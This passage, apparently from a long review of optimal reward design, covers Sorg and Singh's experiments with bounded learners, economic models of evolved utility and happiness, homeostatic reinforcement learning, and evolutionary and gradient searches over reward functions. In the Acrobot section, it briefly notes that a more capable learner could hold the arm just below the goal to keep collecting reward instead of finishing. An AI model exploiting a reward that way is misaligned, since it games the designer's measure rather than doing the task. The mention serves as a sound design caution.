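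| Moves planned ahead | Average steps, food only | Average steps, food and bonus | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

An agent that does no planning moves at random whatever its reward, while one that plans five moves ahead can find the food from the start.

### Limited foresight and memory

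Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern in the grid of three dead-end corridors from the worm experiment. This time the agent could always see the worm, but it planned a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9. The longest trip, from the end of one outer corridor to the end of the other, takes six moves, so the agent eats on the seventh step and the reward arrives on the eighth. For each planning depth, they searched for the best weights on eating and on actions not taken recently. They then tested the best reward function over 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 runs.

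At planning depth 0 the choice of reward made no difference, and at depths of 8 and more the fitness-based reward already produced the best possible behaviour. At depths in between, the agent with the best reward did much better than one with the fitness-based reward, and at some depths it did at least as well as an agent with the fitness-based reward that planned two steps further. Sorg and colleagues expect the gain to be largest at intermediate levels of other kinds of limit too, because a nearly random learner cannot use a better reward and a nearly perfect one does not need it.

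They also reran the hidden-worm experiment for 200,000 steps and added an unbounded agent for comparison. The best reward function had the same weights as before and yielded 0.0745 worms per step. This is more than in the original runs, possibly because those were one-twentieth as long, so early learning counted for more.

The unbounded agent, which plans using its memory of the corridor ends it has checked since its last meal, ate 0.1153 worms per step. With the best reward, the forgetful agent ate about 65% as many.

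### A wrong model of the world

In the Dark Room, the worm is in the top right or bottom right corner, and after each meal it reappears in the other one. Moves go in a random direction a tenth of the time. A dark room in the middle of the grid covers two cells that the agent cannot tell apart. The agent's model represents them as one place, so it predicts that an agent in the dark will sometimes come out on the far side. With the fitness-based reward, the agent keeps entering the room and leaving on the side where it came in.

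The candidate rewards here combined three features, including eating and a measure of how wrong the agent's model had recently been about a transition. If the model gives an outcome a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.1 when the outcome occurs and −0.9 when it doesn't. If 0.9 is the true probability, these errors average out to 0 over many trials. The feature is the square of a running average of such errors, so it stays close to 0 when the errors are due only to chance. In the dark room, the result of a move depends on which half the agent is actually in, so the errors tend to come in runs and the average stays away from 0.

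A penalty for model error might keep a new agent from learning at all, because every agent starts with a bad model of everything. The third feature was therefore a bonus for actions the agent had rarely taken, and this bonus fades as the agent gains experience.

The Windy world has the same kind of trap with a different cause. A fan in the bottom middle cell blows away from the worm. An agent in that cell is pushed back 95% of the time instead of moving as intended. The agent's model assumes that its next position does not depend on where the worm is, which is false in front of the fan. With the fitness-based reward, the agent tries to push through, although walking round would be quicker.

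| Reward | Eating | Model error | Rarely taken actions | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found in Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found in Windy | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
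| Best agent that takes the detour | – | – | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In both worlds, the best reward makes the agent take a longer route around the places it models badly. The 2010 paper calls the agent in the last row optimal, but Sorg's thesis explains that he did not build the unbounded agent for the Dark Room. That agent would probably walk through the room and could score higher than 0.0903. The best reward therefore brings the agent close to the best detour, but not necessarily close to the best possible behaviour.

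Each tuned reward worked nearly as well in the other world as in its own. In the Dark Room, the reward tuned in Windy did as well as the one tuned there. In Windy, the reward tuned in the Dark Room lowered the score by about 3%, whereas the fitness-based reward lowered it by more than half. The weight for eating differs by about a fifth between the two tuned rewards, and rounding all the weights made almost no difference. Fitness near its peak seems to change little with the exact weights, so a search in these worlds would mainly need to find their signs and rough proportions.

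There is little evidence for a flat optimum, though. It consists of three similar sets of weights from two worlds, which Sorg and colleagues built around the same choice between a trap and a detour and used with the same agent. They call the result small and preliminary. In the food-and-water world of the 2009 experiments, a penalty for thirst helped only within a fairly narrow range, so the optimum isn't always flat. Sorg does give a reason to expect some transfer between worlds. These features describe the agent's own experience rather than the layout of a particular world, and the agent uses its current model to decide how to act on them, so the same reward can produce a different route in each world.

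### Coarse estimates and short lives

The last of Sorg and colleagues' 2010 experiments used Acrobot, an existing standard test. Acrobot is a simulated two-link arm that hangs from a fixed joint. The agent can apply torque only at the elbow and has to swing the tip above a line. The designer's measure was how few steps the agent needed to do this 50 times. The agent was a Q-learner that could not store a value for every position and speed, so it divided each dimension into bins and shared its estimates among similar situations.

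Each candidate reward was a constant plus a weight times the height of the tip, which runs from −1 to 1 and has to reach 0.5. The best reward found was about −0.1 plus the height at every resolution (number of bins). It outperformed the fitness-based reward of −1 per step at all resolutions except the coarsest, where the estimates were too crude to use the height. From many starting resolutions, changing the reward helped more than changing the resolution.

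This reward would be risky for a more capable learner. An agent that could hold the tip just under the line would receive almost 0.4 for every step it stayed there, and finishing the task would stop the reward. With the penalty of 1 per step, the agent could only gain by finishing.

The thesis adds lifespan, a limit that applies to every animal. In a 6 × 6 grid that Sorg calls Fish-or-Bait, worms are in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm adds 0.04 to the designer's score and eating a fish adds 1, but the agent can catch a fish only if it carries a worm there without eating it. A Q-learner with the best reward takes about 12,000 steps to learn to do this. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

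For lifetimes under 12,000 steps, the best reward gave a little for worms and nothing for fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent had time to learn to fish but not enough to benefit from it, and the best reward made worms very attractive and penalized fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences. From 26,000 steps on, it rewarded fish and penalized worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait on the way to fish. Sorg also tested rewards that kept the designer's preferences and differed only in a constant added at every step. With the best of these, the agent did not switch to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. When the agent took more random actions, the switch to fishing under the best reward came later, because the agent could eat its bait by accident. Whether the best reward favors worms or fish can therefore depend on how long the agent lives and how often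 it acts at random, even when the world and the scoring rule stay the same.

### How much a reward can repair

Sorg proved that in one setting a reward can compensate for any error in the agent's model. The agent plans without a depth limit, chooses among actions with probabilities that depend on its estimates, and has a reward table with a separate entry for every action in every situation. For each entry, the designer starts with the value that the agent ought to place on the action and subtracts whatever the model wrongly leads it to expect afterwards:

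reward = desired value − γ × value expected in the next state

Suppose the desired value of stepping onto an empty square is 1, but the faulty model leads the agent to expect a value of 5 from the next state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 − 0.99 × 5 = −3.95 cancels the error.

By the theorem, such a table exists, but to fill it in the designer must already know how the agent should behave or find out by trial. Even a small foraging world needs 324 entries. Sorg tested how long it takes to learn the rewards when the agent's model leaves out the walls between the corridors. A program adjusted the reward during the agent's life. The agent eventually reached the best possible score at every planning depth, but this took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. Agents that planned deeper learned more slowly, and the fastest looked only one step ahead and did not use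 the model.

At that extreme the reward function alone determines what the agent does, and planning contributes nothing. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined the best bounded agent as the best program that a given machine can run, without mentioning reward. A designer who could find that program directly would not need a reward function. Sorg argues that a reward function is useful in practice because it lets the designer specify a goal and leave the details to the agent, and because a goal can carry over to a new environment where a fixed list of actions would fail.

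For one kind of limit, Sorg derived the reward from theory instead of guessing which features might help. An agent that is unsure which world it is in ought to consider how each action will change its knowledge, but this usually takes too much computation. A simpler agent plans as if it lived in the average of all the worlds it thinks possible, so it places no value on gaining information. Sorg gave this agent a bonus that grows with its uncertainty about the result of an action, and proved a bound on how much experience it needs to come close to the best performance with high probability. The bound covers the worst case and does not identify the best size for the bonus, so the designer still has to find that by trial.

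### When to improve the learner instead

Changing the reward does not help a learner that is already good enough for its world, or one whose reward function lacks the necessary information. Sorg found that when the worm was hidden, rewards based only on the current situation and action did poorly because they could not depend on where the agent had already looked. The agent needs some record of its history, either in its memory or in the inputs to its reward.

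If a planner's only fault is that it does not look far enough ahead, the designer can fix this more directly by adding to the end of each planned path an estimate of the fitness still to come. Sorg shows that if these estimates are exact, no change of reward can do better. In the six-cell corridor, an estimate that rises towards cell 6 would send the two-move planner straight to the food. But supplying that estimate requires knowing where the food is, while the bonus for neglected cells works without that knowledge.

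Sorg proved that these end-of-path estimates are equivalent to potential-based shaping, so two paths with the same start and end always receive the same adjustment. A general reward can treat the two paths differently, which helps when the planner makes mistakes in the middle of its paths, as it does when it samples possible futures at random instead of working through all of them. Sorg tested such a planner on the board game Othello, against opponents that planned equally far ahead. The best reward did better than the end-of-path estimates when the planner looked 16 moves ahead. It had no advantage at 2 moves, and at 32 the best results of the two methods were not reliably different.

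None of these comparisons counts the computing time needed to find the reward. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) uses the term weak mitigation for cases where some reward improves on the fitness-based one, however long it takes to find. Strong mitigation requires that a designer with a fixed amount of computing time per decision do better by spending part of it on learning a reward than by spending all of it on planning. In the paper's programs, one component keeps adjusting the reward while another plans with the current version.

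Their first test was a 5 × 3 foraging grid, with planners that looked between 3 and 11 steps ahead. If the computer had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, it was better to plan less deeply and use the rest of the time to search for a reward. With more time than that, plain deeper planning won, and at 11 steps it was optimal. Bratman and colleagues found similar crossover points in other tasks, where the planner sampled possible futures and had a model supplied in advance:

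| Task | Learning a reward wins below |
|---|---|
| Larger foraging grid with pits | about 8 milliseconds per decision |
| The same grid with dark rooms that the model ignores | about 2 milliseconds per decision |
| Taxi collecting and delivering a passenger | about 4 milliseconds per decision |

When the planners in the two foraging grids had to learn their own models, learning a reward performed best at every time limit tested. Bratman and colleagues attribute this partly to the exploration bonus, which also helped the planners learn their models faster.

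In the taxi experiment, none of the 36 candidate rewards helped much if the agent kept it throughout. The agent improved only when the program chose a reward according to the current state, in effect setting one subgoal after another. Even this approach failed when the planner also had to learn its model, perhaps because the planner's behaviour kept changing while the program was still learning which rewards worked.

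On Othello, learning the reward almost doubled the time per decision in the most demanding setting, but the combined agent still played better than a conventional planner given the same amount of time. In these tests, spending some of the computing time on the reward was better than spending it all on planning only when there was too little time per decision to plan properly. Bratman and colleagues add that a search that takes a lot of computing can still be worthwhile if the reward it finds stays in use for a long time, as an inherited drive does over many generations.

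## Why evolved rewards depend on knowledge, comparison and bodily need

Economists approach the origin of rewards by asking why people have a utility function, their term for whatever ranks a person's options, and why it covers food, sex and status instead of descendants alone. Utility in these models corresponds to the reward function. They treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, sets the pay of another, the agent, who knows things that the principal does not. A farmer who cannot watch the pickers, for example, pays them by the basket. In the evolutionary version, natural selection is the principal, the animal is the agent and utility is the pay. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, a working paper that they published in 2007, explain that selection would reward results and leave the method to the animal because only the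 animal has local knowledge, such as which trees are in fruit today.

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studies a bandit problem, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it does not know. The paper shows that an agent whose utility follows the expected number of offspring can adapt quickly to any payoffs with a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. Robson also argues against rewarding only offspring, because births are too rare for an animal to learn from, while a reward for nutrients gives it feedback at every meal.

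### What an agent that misjudges the world should like

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a different reason for liking food and sex, which holds even for an agent that makes a single decision and has no chance to learn. Suppose a monkey can cross open ground to a fig tree or stay where it is. Its chance of surviving long enough to reproduce is p if it goes and q if it stays, so selection favours going whenever p is greater than q. The monkey sees only cues to p and q, and it turns every cue into an estimate by the same rule. Its estimate of p − q is δ. Reproducing gives the monkey a utility of 1, and eating gives it a utility of y, whatever happens afterwards. The monkey therefore goes if

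y + δ > 0

If the monkey judges the odds correctly, the best y is 0. It then crosses the open ground exactly when doing so seems to improve its chances, and a liking for figs would only tempt it to cross on days when it should stay. An agent that fully understood the world would therefore do best by wanting only descendants. Sorg's conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from other rewards is the same idea in reinforcement learning.

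If the monkey misjudges the odds, y can correct the error. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that at the best y, p and q are equal on average when the monkey is undecided (δ = −y). If going were better in those cases, a slightly stronger liking for figs would improve the monkey's choices, and if staying were better, a slightly weaker one would.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the agent sees it exactly, while q is always 1/3 but the agent's cue to it is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best y is 1/3. Working out the agent's chances of success gives:

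| Agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Wants only success (y = 0) | 50.0% |
| Also likes the act itself (y = 1/3) | 52.5% |
| Knows that q is 1/3 | 55.6% |

The liking recovers a little under half of what the agent loses through ignorance. Here the agent is too optimistic about staying, because its noisy cue averages 1/2. But Samuelson and Swinkels show in another example that an agent can be right on average about both options and still do better with a reward or penalty for the act. A small change in y alters only close decisions, so only errors in those decisions matter.

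Suppose that when an agent estimates the advantage of an act at δ, the true advantage is on average 0.1 + 0.5δ. An agent that typically estimates it at 0.6 is too optimistic, because the true advantage is then 0.4. Yet the best y, the amount added to the estimate before the agent decides, is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, which pushes the agent further towards the act. This is because the true advantage reaches 0 only when the estimate falls to −0.2. If the estimates carried less information, so that the true advantage was on average 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best y would be 1, enough to overrule almost any judgement against the act. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. A person can hold off for a few seconds, but is unlikely ever to have good evidence that not blinking is wise.

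So how strongly an animal likes something need not match how important that thing is. For example, an animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it does not need a separate reward for courtship.

The argument works only if selection can adjust likings more easily than beliefs. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a mutation can readily make an animal like carrots a little more, whereas evolution would have to search vastly more possibilities to produce a brain born with knowledge of vitamin A and its effects. They admit that no animal uses one rule for all its cues, and claim only that an animal has few ways of judging compared with the number of situations it meets.

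They use the same reasoning to explain temptation. A hunter may have good evidence about the dangers of today's hunt but poor evidence about whether famine will come next year. Selection would therefore give more weight to his judgement about hunting than to his judgement about whether to eat a steak in front of him. A single reward for eating steak cannot set both weights, but adding a penalty for leaving a visible steak uneaten can, because the penalty applies only when the steak is at hand. In a numerical example, they find that the best reward for accepting an option is 1/8 and the best penalty for refusing it when it is in view is 1/4, so the total incentive to accept a visible option is 3/8. Such a person may avoid a steakhouse even when certain to order the salad, because refusing the steak would hurt.

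Fear of snakes follows from a related argument about what an animal can learn. Suppose a swamp with poisonous snakes kills one visitor in 1,000 and gives the others no warning, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is twice as deadly per occasion, but those who survive eating it learn that it is dangerous. Someone who crosses the swamp 1,000 times has a 63% chance of dying, and until then every crossing seems to confirm that the swamp is safe. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that animals should evolve an innate fear of dangers they cannot learn about in time.

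Their theorems show that these rewards would be useful to an agent with the stated faults. To argue that people have such rewards for this reason, they rely on everyday examples and existing psychological work on temptation. They do not measure how far anyone misjudges the value of food.

### A signal with a limited range

Rayo and Becker limit the agent's reward signal, which they call happiness, rather than its beliefs. Happiness can only vary between a floor and a ceiling, which they set at 0 and 1, because a brain has a finite number of neurons. The agent also cannot tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount, so it picks at random among all the options that seem as good as the best one. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, similarly suggests why utility might adapt to circumstances. Rayo and Becker compare an adaptive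 utility to an eye that adjusts to the light, or a voltmeter set to the range of the voltage it measures.

Both limits are needed. If happiness had no ceiling, it could rise so steeply with every fruit that the agent would notice even the smallest difference. If the agent could notice any difference, every happiness function that rose with the number of fruits would lead to the same choices.

Suppose a gatherer chooses between two patches of fruit, one of which yields 3 fruits on average and the other 2, with these chances:

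| Fruits found | Better patch | Worse patch | Difference | Even reward | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap in expected happiness between the patches is the sum, over all outcomes, of the difference in chances times the reward. The gap is widest when the reward is 1 for every outcome that the better patch makes more likely and 0 for every outcome that it makes less likely. This is the step reward in the last column, and it gives a gap of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. The even reward, which rises by 0.2 with each fruit, gives a gap of only 0.2. A gatherer who cannot notice gaps under 0.3 would choose the better patch with the step reward but at random with the even one.

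The step's position matters as much as its shape. Here the step is at 3 fruits, the average of the better patch. If it were at 1 or 5, the gap would be only 0.1. Rayo and Becker prove the general result for an agent with a continuous range of options and luck that clusters around an average. As the smallest noticeable gap shrinks towards zero, the step moves to the output the agent can expect from its best choice.

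A perfect step is an extreme case. If very high and very low happiness strain the body, the best function is a smooth S-shaped curve that is steepest at the expected output. The curve also rises more gradually if the agent knows things about its prospects that the function cannot take into account.

### Habituation and comparison with others

Suppose a good season adds 5 fruits to every outcome in both patches. If the step stayed at 3, the gatherer would be equally happy in both, so the step has to move to 8 to restore the gap between them. Rayo and Becker derive habituation from this need to keep the step at the output the agent can currently expect.

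The best position for the step depends on what predicts output. If conditions drift at random from one day to the next, the best forecast of today's output is yesterday's, so the gatherer is happy when today's output at least matches yesterday's. If conditions change slowly but also fluctuate from day to day, the best forecast is a weighted average of output over many past days, and habituation takes longer. In either case, average happiness is the same in rich and poor times.

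When luck affects all gatherers alike, the best reward depends on comparison with others. If a drought halves everyone's haul, a person's own haul is a poor measure of how well she chose, but her haul relative to the group's average is a good one. The reward should then step up at the group's average, for the same reason that some firms pay their staff by relative performance.

When conditions both persist and affect everyone, the two adjustments combine:

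step = own output yesterday + (average of others today − average of others yesterday)

Suppose you and your neighbours each gathered 20 fruits yesterday. Today they gather 25 and you gather 20 again, so your step is 20 + (25 − 20) = 25 and you are unhappy. If everyone gathers the same amounts tomorrow, your step will be 20 + (25 − 25) = 20, and you will be happy again although you are still behind. Rayo and Becker thus predict that people get used to other people's success as well as their own. This is one of the more testable results in their paper, because ordinary models of envy, in which only the current gap counts, do not imply it. Rayo and Becker see some support for it in the argument of several economists that, once basic needs are met, income affects reported happiness mainly through relative position.

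An agent that foresaw its own habituation might hold back today to be more easily pleased tomorrow. Rayo and Becker note that people tend to underestimate how far they will adapt, which would remove this reason to hold back. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that selection could also reduce the problem by separating the utility that guides a choice from the utility felt afterwards. This would explain why people routinely overestimate how good the things they choose will feel.

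### Simulated learners that compare

Rayo and Becker's agent already knows the chances attached to each option. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether habituation and comparison also help an agent that has to learn. They applied the optimal reward framework to Q-learners with this reward function:

reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the designer's reward, which is also used for scoring. Q is the agent's current estimate for the action it took, so the second term rewards doing better than expected. The third term compares r with an aspiration level, ρ. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of the three weights, along with different aspiration levels, and kept the best of each type.

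Three of the main tests used a 7 × 7 grid with walls. Food lay in one corner, and the agent started in the opposite one. Food gave a reward of 1 per step, poison squares gave −1, and some squares were traps that were hard to leave. In one version, the agent could stay at the food after finding it. In another, each meal moved the agent to a random square. In the third, the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps.

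| Version | Steps | Designer's reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 2,500 | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Each meal moves the agent | 12,500 | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves | 5,000 | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The aspiration level works like the penalty for hungry steps in the boxes experiment. The reward at every empty square falls short of that level, so the agent moves on to squares it has not tried, while the agent with only the designer's reward wanders until it finds the food by chance.

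Low value estimates help when the food moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 per step at the food learns to value that square at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, and is slow to leave once the food has gone. With an aspiration level of 0.95, the agent earns only 0.05 per step there, so the estimate settles at 5 and the agent leaves sooner. Adding the expectation term lowers the estimate to about 1.04, and the agent leaves even sooner.

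Dubey and colleagues report that comparison cannot be reduced to optimistic starting estimates. For a fixed aspiration level, this is hard to reconcile with Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping rewards and starting estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 0.05 from every reward has the same effect on the agent's choices as adding 5 to all its starting estimates, so optimism alone would account for the gain from a fixed aspiration level. This argument does not apply to the expectation term or a changing aspiration level, because they depend on what the agent has learned or on how long it has lived.

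Comparison hurt the agents, or failed to help them, under several conditions. Scores fell when the aspiration level was too high or too low. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would find empty squares rewarding and would probably never find the food. The best level was 0.9 in two of the versions in the table and 0.05 in the other, so a level that works well in one world can work badly in another.

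In a larger 13 × 13 grid, where food was harder to find, the best aspiration level was only 0.001, and even that became harmful. The agent with only the aspiration term scored 103, while the one that also had the expectation term scored 130. Dubey and colleagues studied the problem in a simpler version of the grid, where every meal sent the agent back to its starting squares. It had been disappointed there so often that it began to avoid the food, taking three steps to reach it from the next square instead of one. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life raised its score from 132 to 145.

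The other tests were bandit problems with ten options. When the options were clearly different, a fixed aspiration level raised the total over 5,000 choices from 4,384 to 4,649, and a rising one raised it to 4,796. When the options were nearly identical, the agents that compared rewards with an aspiration level scored no better than the plain agent (4,786 and 4,791 against 4,792), and their own reward was lower throughout. When the payoffs drifted constantly, a fixed aspiration level lowered the average score from 32,220 to 30,880. One that rose at every step raised it to 34,609, but the agent's own reward kept falling. The scores in that test had a standard deviation of about 10,000, so these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

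Dubey and colleagues suggest that these rewards could be favoured whatever an agent's cognitive limits. But their Q-learners were themselves limited, because they explored mostly by acting at random. In the bandit problem with clearly different, unchanging options, a standard algorithm that tracks its own uncertainty scored 4,876 without an aspiration level, more than any of the agents that used comparison. The simulations also do not test Rayo and Becker's account of envy, because the designer supplied the aspiration level and no agent compared itself with another.

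### Reward as a shrinking deficit

None of these models includes the body's needs, so none explains why the same fig is worth more to a hungry monkey. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2011, does so by turning Hull's idea of drive reduction into a formula. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review the theory. The body has a number of internal variables, such as water and energy, with levels h₁, h₂ and so on, and each has a set point, h₁\*, h₂\* and so on. The drive D measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

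D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ᵐ + |h₂\* − h₂|ᵐ + …)^(1/n)

The reward for an event is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The constants m and n determine the shape of the drive, and when m = n = 2, the drive is ordinary distance.

Suppose an animal lacks 3 units of water and 4 of energy, so that D = √(9 + 16) = 5. Drinking 3 units of water reduces D to 4, a reward of 1. If the animal lacked only the water, the same drink would reduce D from 3 to 0, a reward of 3, so hunger makes water less rewarding. An animal with no deficit that drank 3 units would get a reward of −3.

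If m is greater than n, the theory also predicts caution. With m = 4 and n = 2, an animal that lacks only water has a drive D equal to the square of its deficit. If it lacks 4 units, a certain drink of 2 units reduces D from 16 to 4, a reward of 12. An even chance of 4 units or none gives a reward of 16 or 0, which averages 8.

An animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its body close to the set points over time. For a discount factor γ, the reward splits into two parts:

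D before − D after = (D before − γ × D after) − (1 − γ) × D after

The first part is potential-based shaping, with −D as the potential, so it does not affect which policy is best. The second is a penalty at each step for the remaining deficit, equal to 1% of that deficit when γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the penalty would disappear and the animal would have no reason to hurry back to its set points. Because the learner looks ahead, it can also act before a need arises. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent that heard a bell before each spell of cold learned to shiver when it heard the bell.

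Yoshida and colleagues cite several kinds of finding as evidence for the theory. Nerve pathways that track the body's state lead to brain areas whose dopamine neurons signal reward and predicted reward. Experiments have found that changes in the body's state alter those signals in ways that fit the theory. For example, Grove and colleagues (2022) identified a pathway in mice that carries information about fluid balance to the dopamine system, and showed that mice can learn to prefer drinks that rehydrate them better. Other researchers have found that one need reduces the value of what satisfies another, as in the example of water and hunger, and have used the theory to model this behaviour.

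This is good evidence that bodily state helps to determine reward. It is weaker evidence for the formula, since many other rules that make water more rewarding to a thirsty animal would fit the same findings. The review is also not independent, because Gutkin co-wrote it. Like Hull's theory, this one has trouble explaining why solving a puzzle is rewarding, since doing so corrects no shortage of food or water. Yoshida and colleagues treat rewards for exploring as a complement to the homeostatic reward. They also describe an extension in which the taste of food predicts its effect on the body, which could explain why a calorie-free sweetener is rewarding.

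### Which limit, and what would refute it

Each account traces reward to a different limit, and therefore stands or falls on different observations:

| Account | Limit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Samuelson and Swinkels | The agent misjudges the consequences of its acts | Likings and fears just as strong where animals judge consequences correctly in close decisions |
| Rayo and Becker | Reward has a floor, a ceiling and few gradations | Lasting gains in happiness from a lasting improvement that people have come to expect |
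| Dubey and colleagues | The agent explores poorly | Comparison that does not lead animals to try new options |
| Homeostatic reward | The body must stay near its set points | Food as rewarding after a full meal as before it |

If a fully fed animal gets more food than it expected, Rayo and Becker's function gives the highest possible reward, while the homeostatic formula gives a negative one. A starving animal that gets slightly less than it expected would receive the lowest possible reward under Rayo and Becker's function, but one well above zero under the homeostatic formula. Food is less appealing after a meal, which favours the homeostatic account for eating, although Rayo and Becker could reply that output should be measured by what the food does for the animal, not by its quantity.

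Money, by contrast, seems to fit a step better than a set point. Yoshida and colleagues cite a proposal that people's financial goals act as set points. Taken literally, the formula would then make earning more than the goal unpleasant. A step that moves up with expected income does not have this consequence, and it fits better with the idea that people soon get used to a rise in pay.

Samuelson and Swinkels's account is the hardest to refute, because almost any stubborn liking could make up for some mistake that ancestors made. To test it, researchers would need to measure the mistake separately from the liking. The fear of snakes comes closest to allowing such a test, since the account predicts inborn fear of dangers that kill without warning and little inborn fear of those that usually cause a survivable illness first. Researchers could check this prediction by comparing inborn fears across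 many dangers.

All the economists' models also describe where selection would end up in a stable ancestral environment, not the path it took. Rayo and Becker say their results apply only to the extent that people still have the traits that evolved there. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios overlook ideas from other evolutionary research, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

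## How the search over reward functions is carried out

Singh and colleagues scored tens of thousands of reward functions one by one. Later researchers used the scores of earlier candidates to choose what to try next, which takes far less computing. They kept the same two loops and still judged each candidate by a measure that the designer chose.

### Breeding reward functions

The search can use earlier scores by imitating natural selection. The program starts with a population of random reward functions, tests each one on new agents, and replaces the low scorers with altered copies of the high scorers. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, note that this method works where no derivative exists, because it needs only a score for each candidate. It also copes well with local optima, which are candidates that score higher than all their close neighbours but are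 not the best overall.

Niekum's *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) used genetic programming to evolve programs that took in facts about the agent's situation and returned a reward. Niekum tested them in the food-and-water world of the 2009 experiments. When the programs could read only hunger and thirst, as in the exhaustive search, the best one achieved higher fitness than that search's best reward function, because the exhaustive search had tried only a coarse grid of values. When the programs could also read the agent's position, the search lagged for about ten generations but ended slightly ahead.

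Niekum then added two or four variables that held only random integers, and the search slowed slightly. In the earlier experiments, people had decided which facts the reward could depend on. Here selection partly determined which variables the reward used, although the evidence comes from one small world and Niekum described the results as preliminary.

Stefan Elfwing and colleagues ran a narrower search. According to Bai and colleagues, it evolved a learner's settings together with the weights of a potential-based shaping reward, for agents that had to capture food. A search limited to shaping cannot find a reward like the one for opening boxes. Bai and colleagues call such methods Darwinian because each generation inherits only the settings and starts learning from nothing. They consider this a weakness because everything the parents learned is lost. For the optimal rewards problem, however,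 it is the right test, since newborn animals don't inherit what their parents learned either.

Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, ran the search on three real wheeled robots that shared an enclosure with battery packs and obstacles. The robots received fixed extrinsic rewards for avoiding collisions, recharging from the packs and "mating", in which they exchanged software genes by infrared. The search evolved an intrinsic reward for seeing a battery pack or another robot. Each robot maximized its intrinsic reward subject to constraints on the extrinsic ones, and without those constraints the robots just wandered about. The evolved rewards led them to approach packs and each other, and all three were foraging after about 130 minutes. Because the robots run in real time, a colony of three can test only a few candidate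 rewards.

A search that judges reward functions only by score sometimes selects an odd one. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, trained agents to play the video game Pong, using a Q-learner that stores its estimates in a neural network. Each candidate reward function gave 0 or 1 while the ball was in each of three zones: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. This made eight candidates. After every million steps of training, the program tested the candidates and dropped the worst one for each of three goals.

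When the goal was to win, the surviving reward function rewarded a ball behind the opponent's paddle, as expected. When the goal was to keep the ball in play as long as possible, it rewarded a ball between the paddles but also one behind the opponent's. When the goal was to lose, the surviving function gave no reward. An agent that learns nothing loses nearly every point anyway, so several other functions did about as well, and the program broke ties at random. When a goal is that easy, the surviving reward function shows almost nothing about what a good one looks like.

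### Following the slope of the score

Selection uses only the fact that one candidate scored higher than another. If the score changes smoothly with the reward function's parameters, η (eta), a program can also calculate which way to adjust each one.

Sorg, Lewis and Singh did this in 2010 for agents that plan, in a method called policy gradient for reward design. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, explain the idea behind it. A planner works out a value for each action from the reward function, so the reward function influences which action the planner takes. If the planner turns the values into probabilities smoothly, the program can differentiate through the whole calculation. In its simplest form the adjustment is

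change in η = step size × fitness that followed × d log(probability of the action) / dη

Suppose a bonus for neglected actions made the planner more likely to enter a corridor where it found a worm. The derivative of the probability of that choice with respect to the bonus is positive, and the worm added fitness, so the program raises the bonus. The program changes the reward and leaves the planner as it is. In 2016, Guo and colleagues extended the method to Atari games, where the reward function takes images as input and the planner uses the game's emulator as its model.

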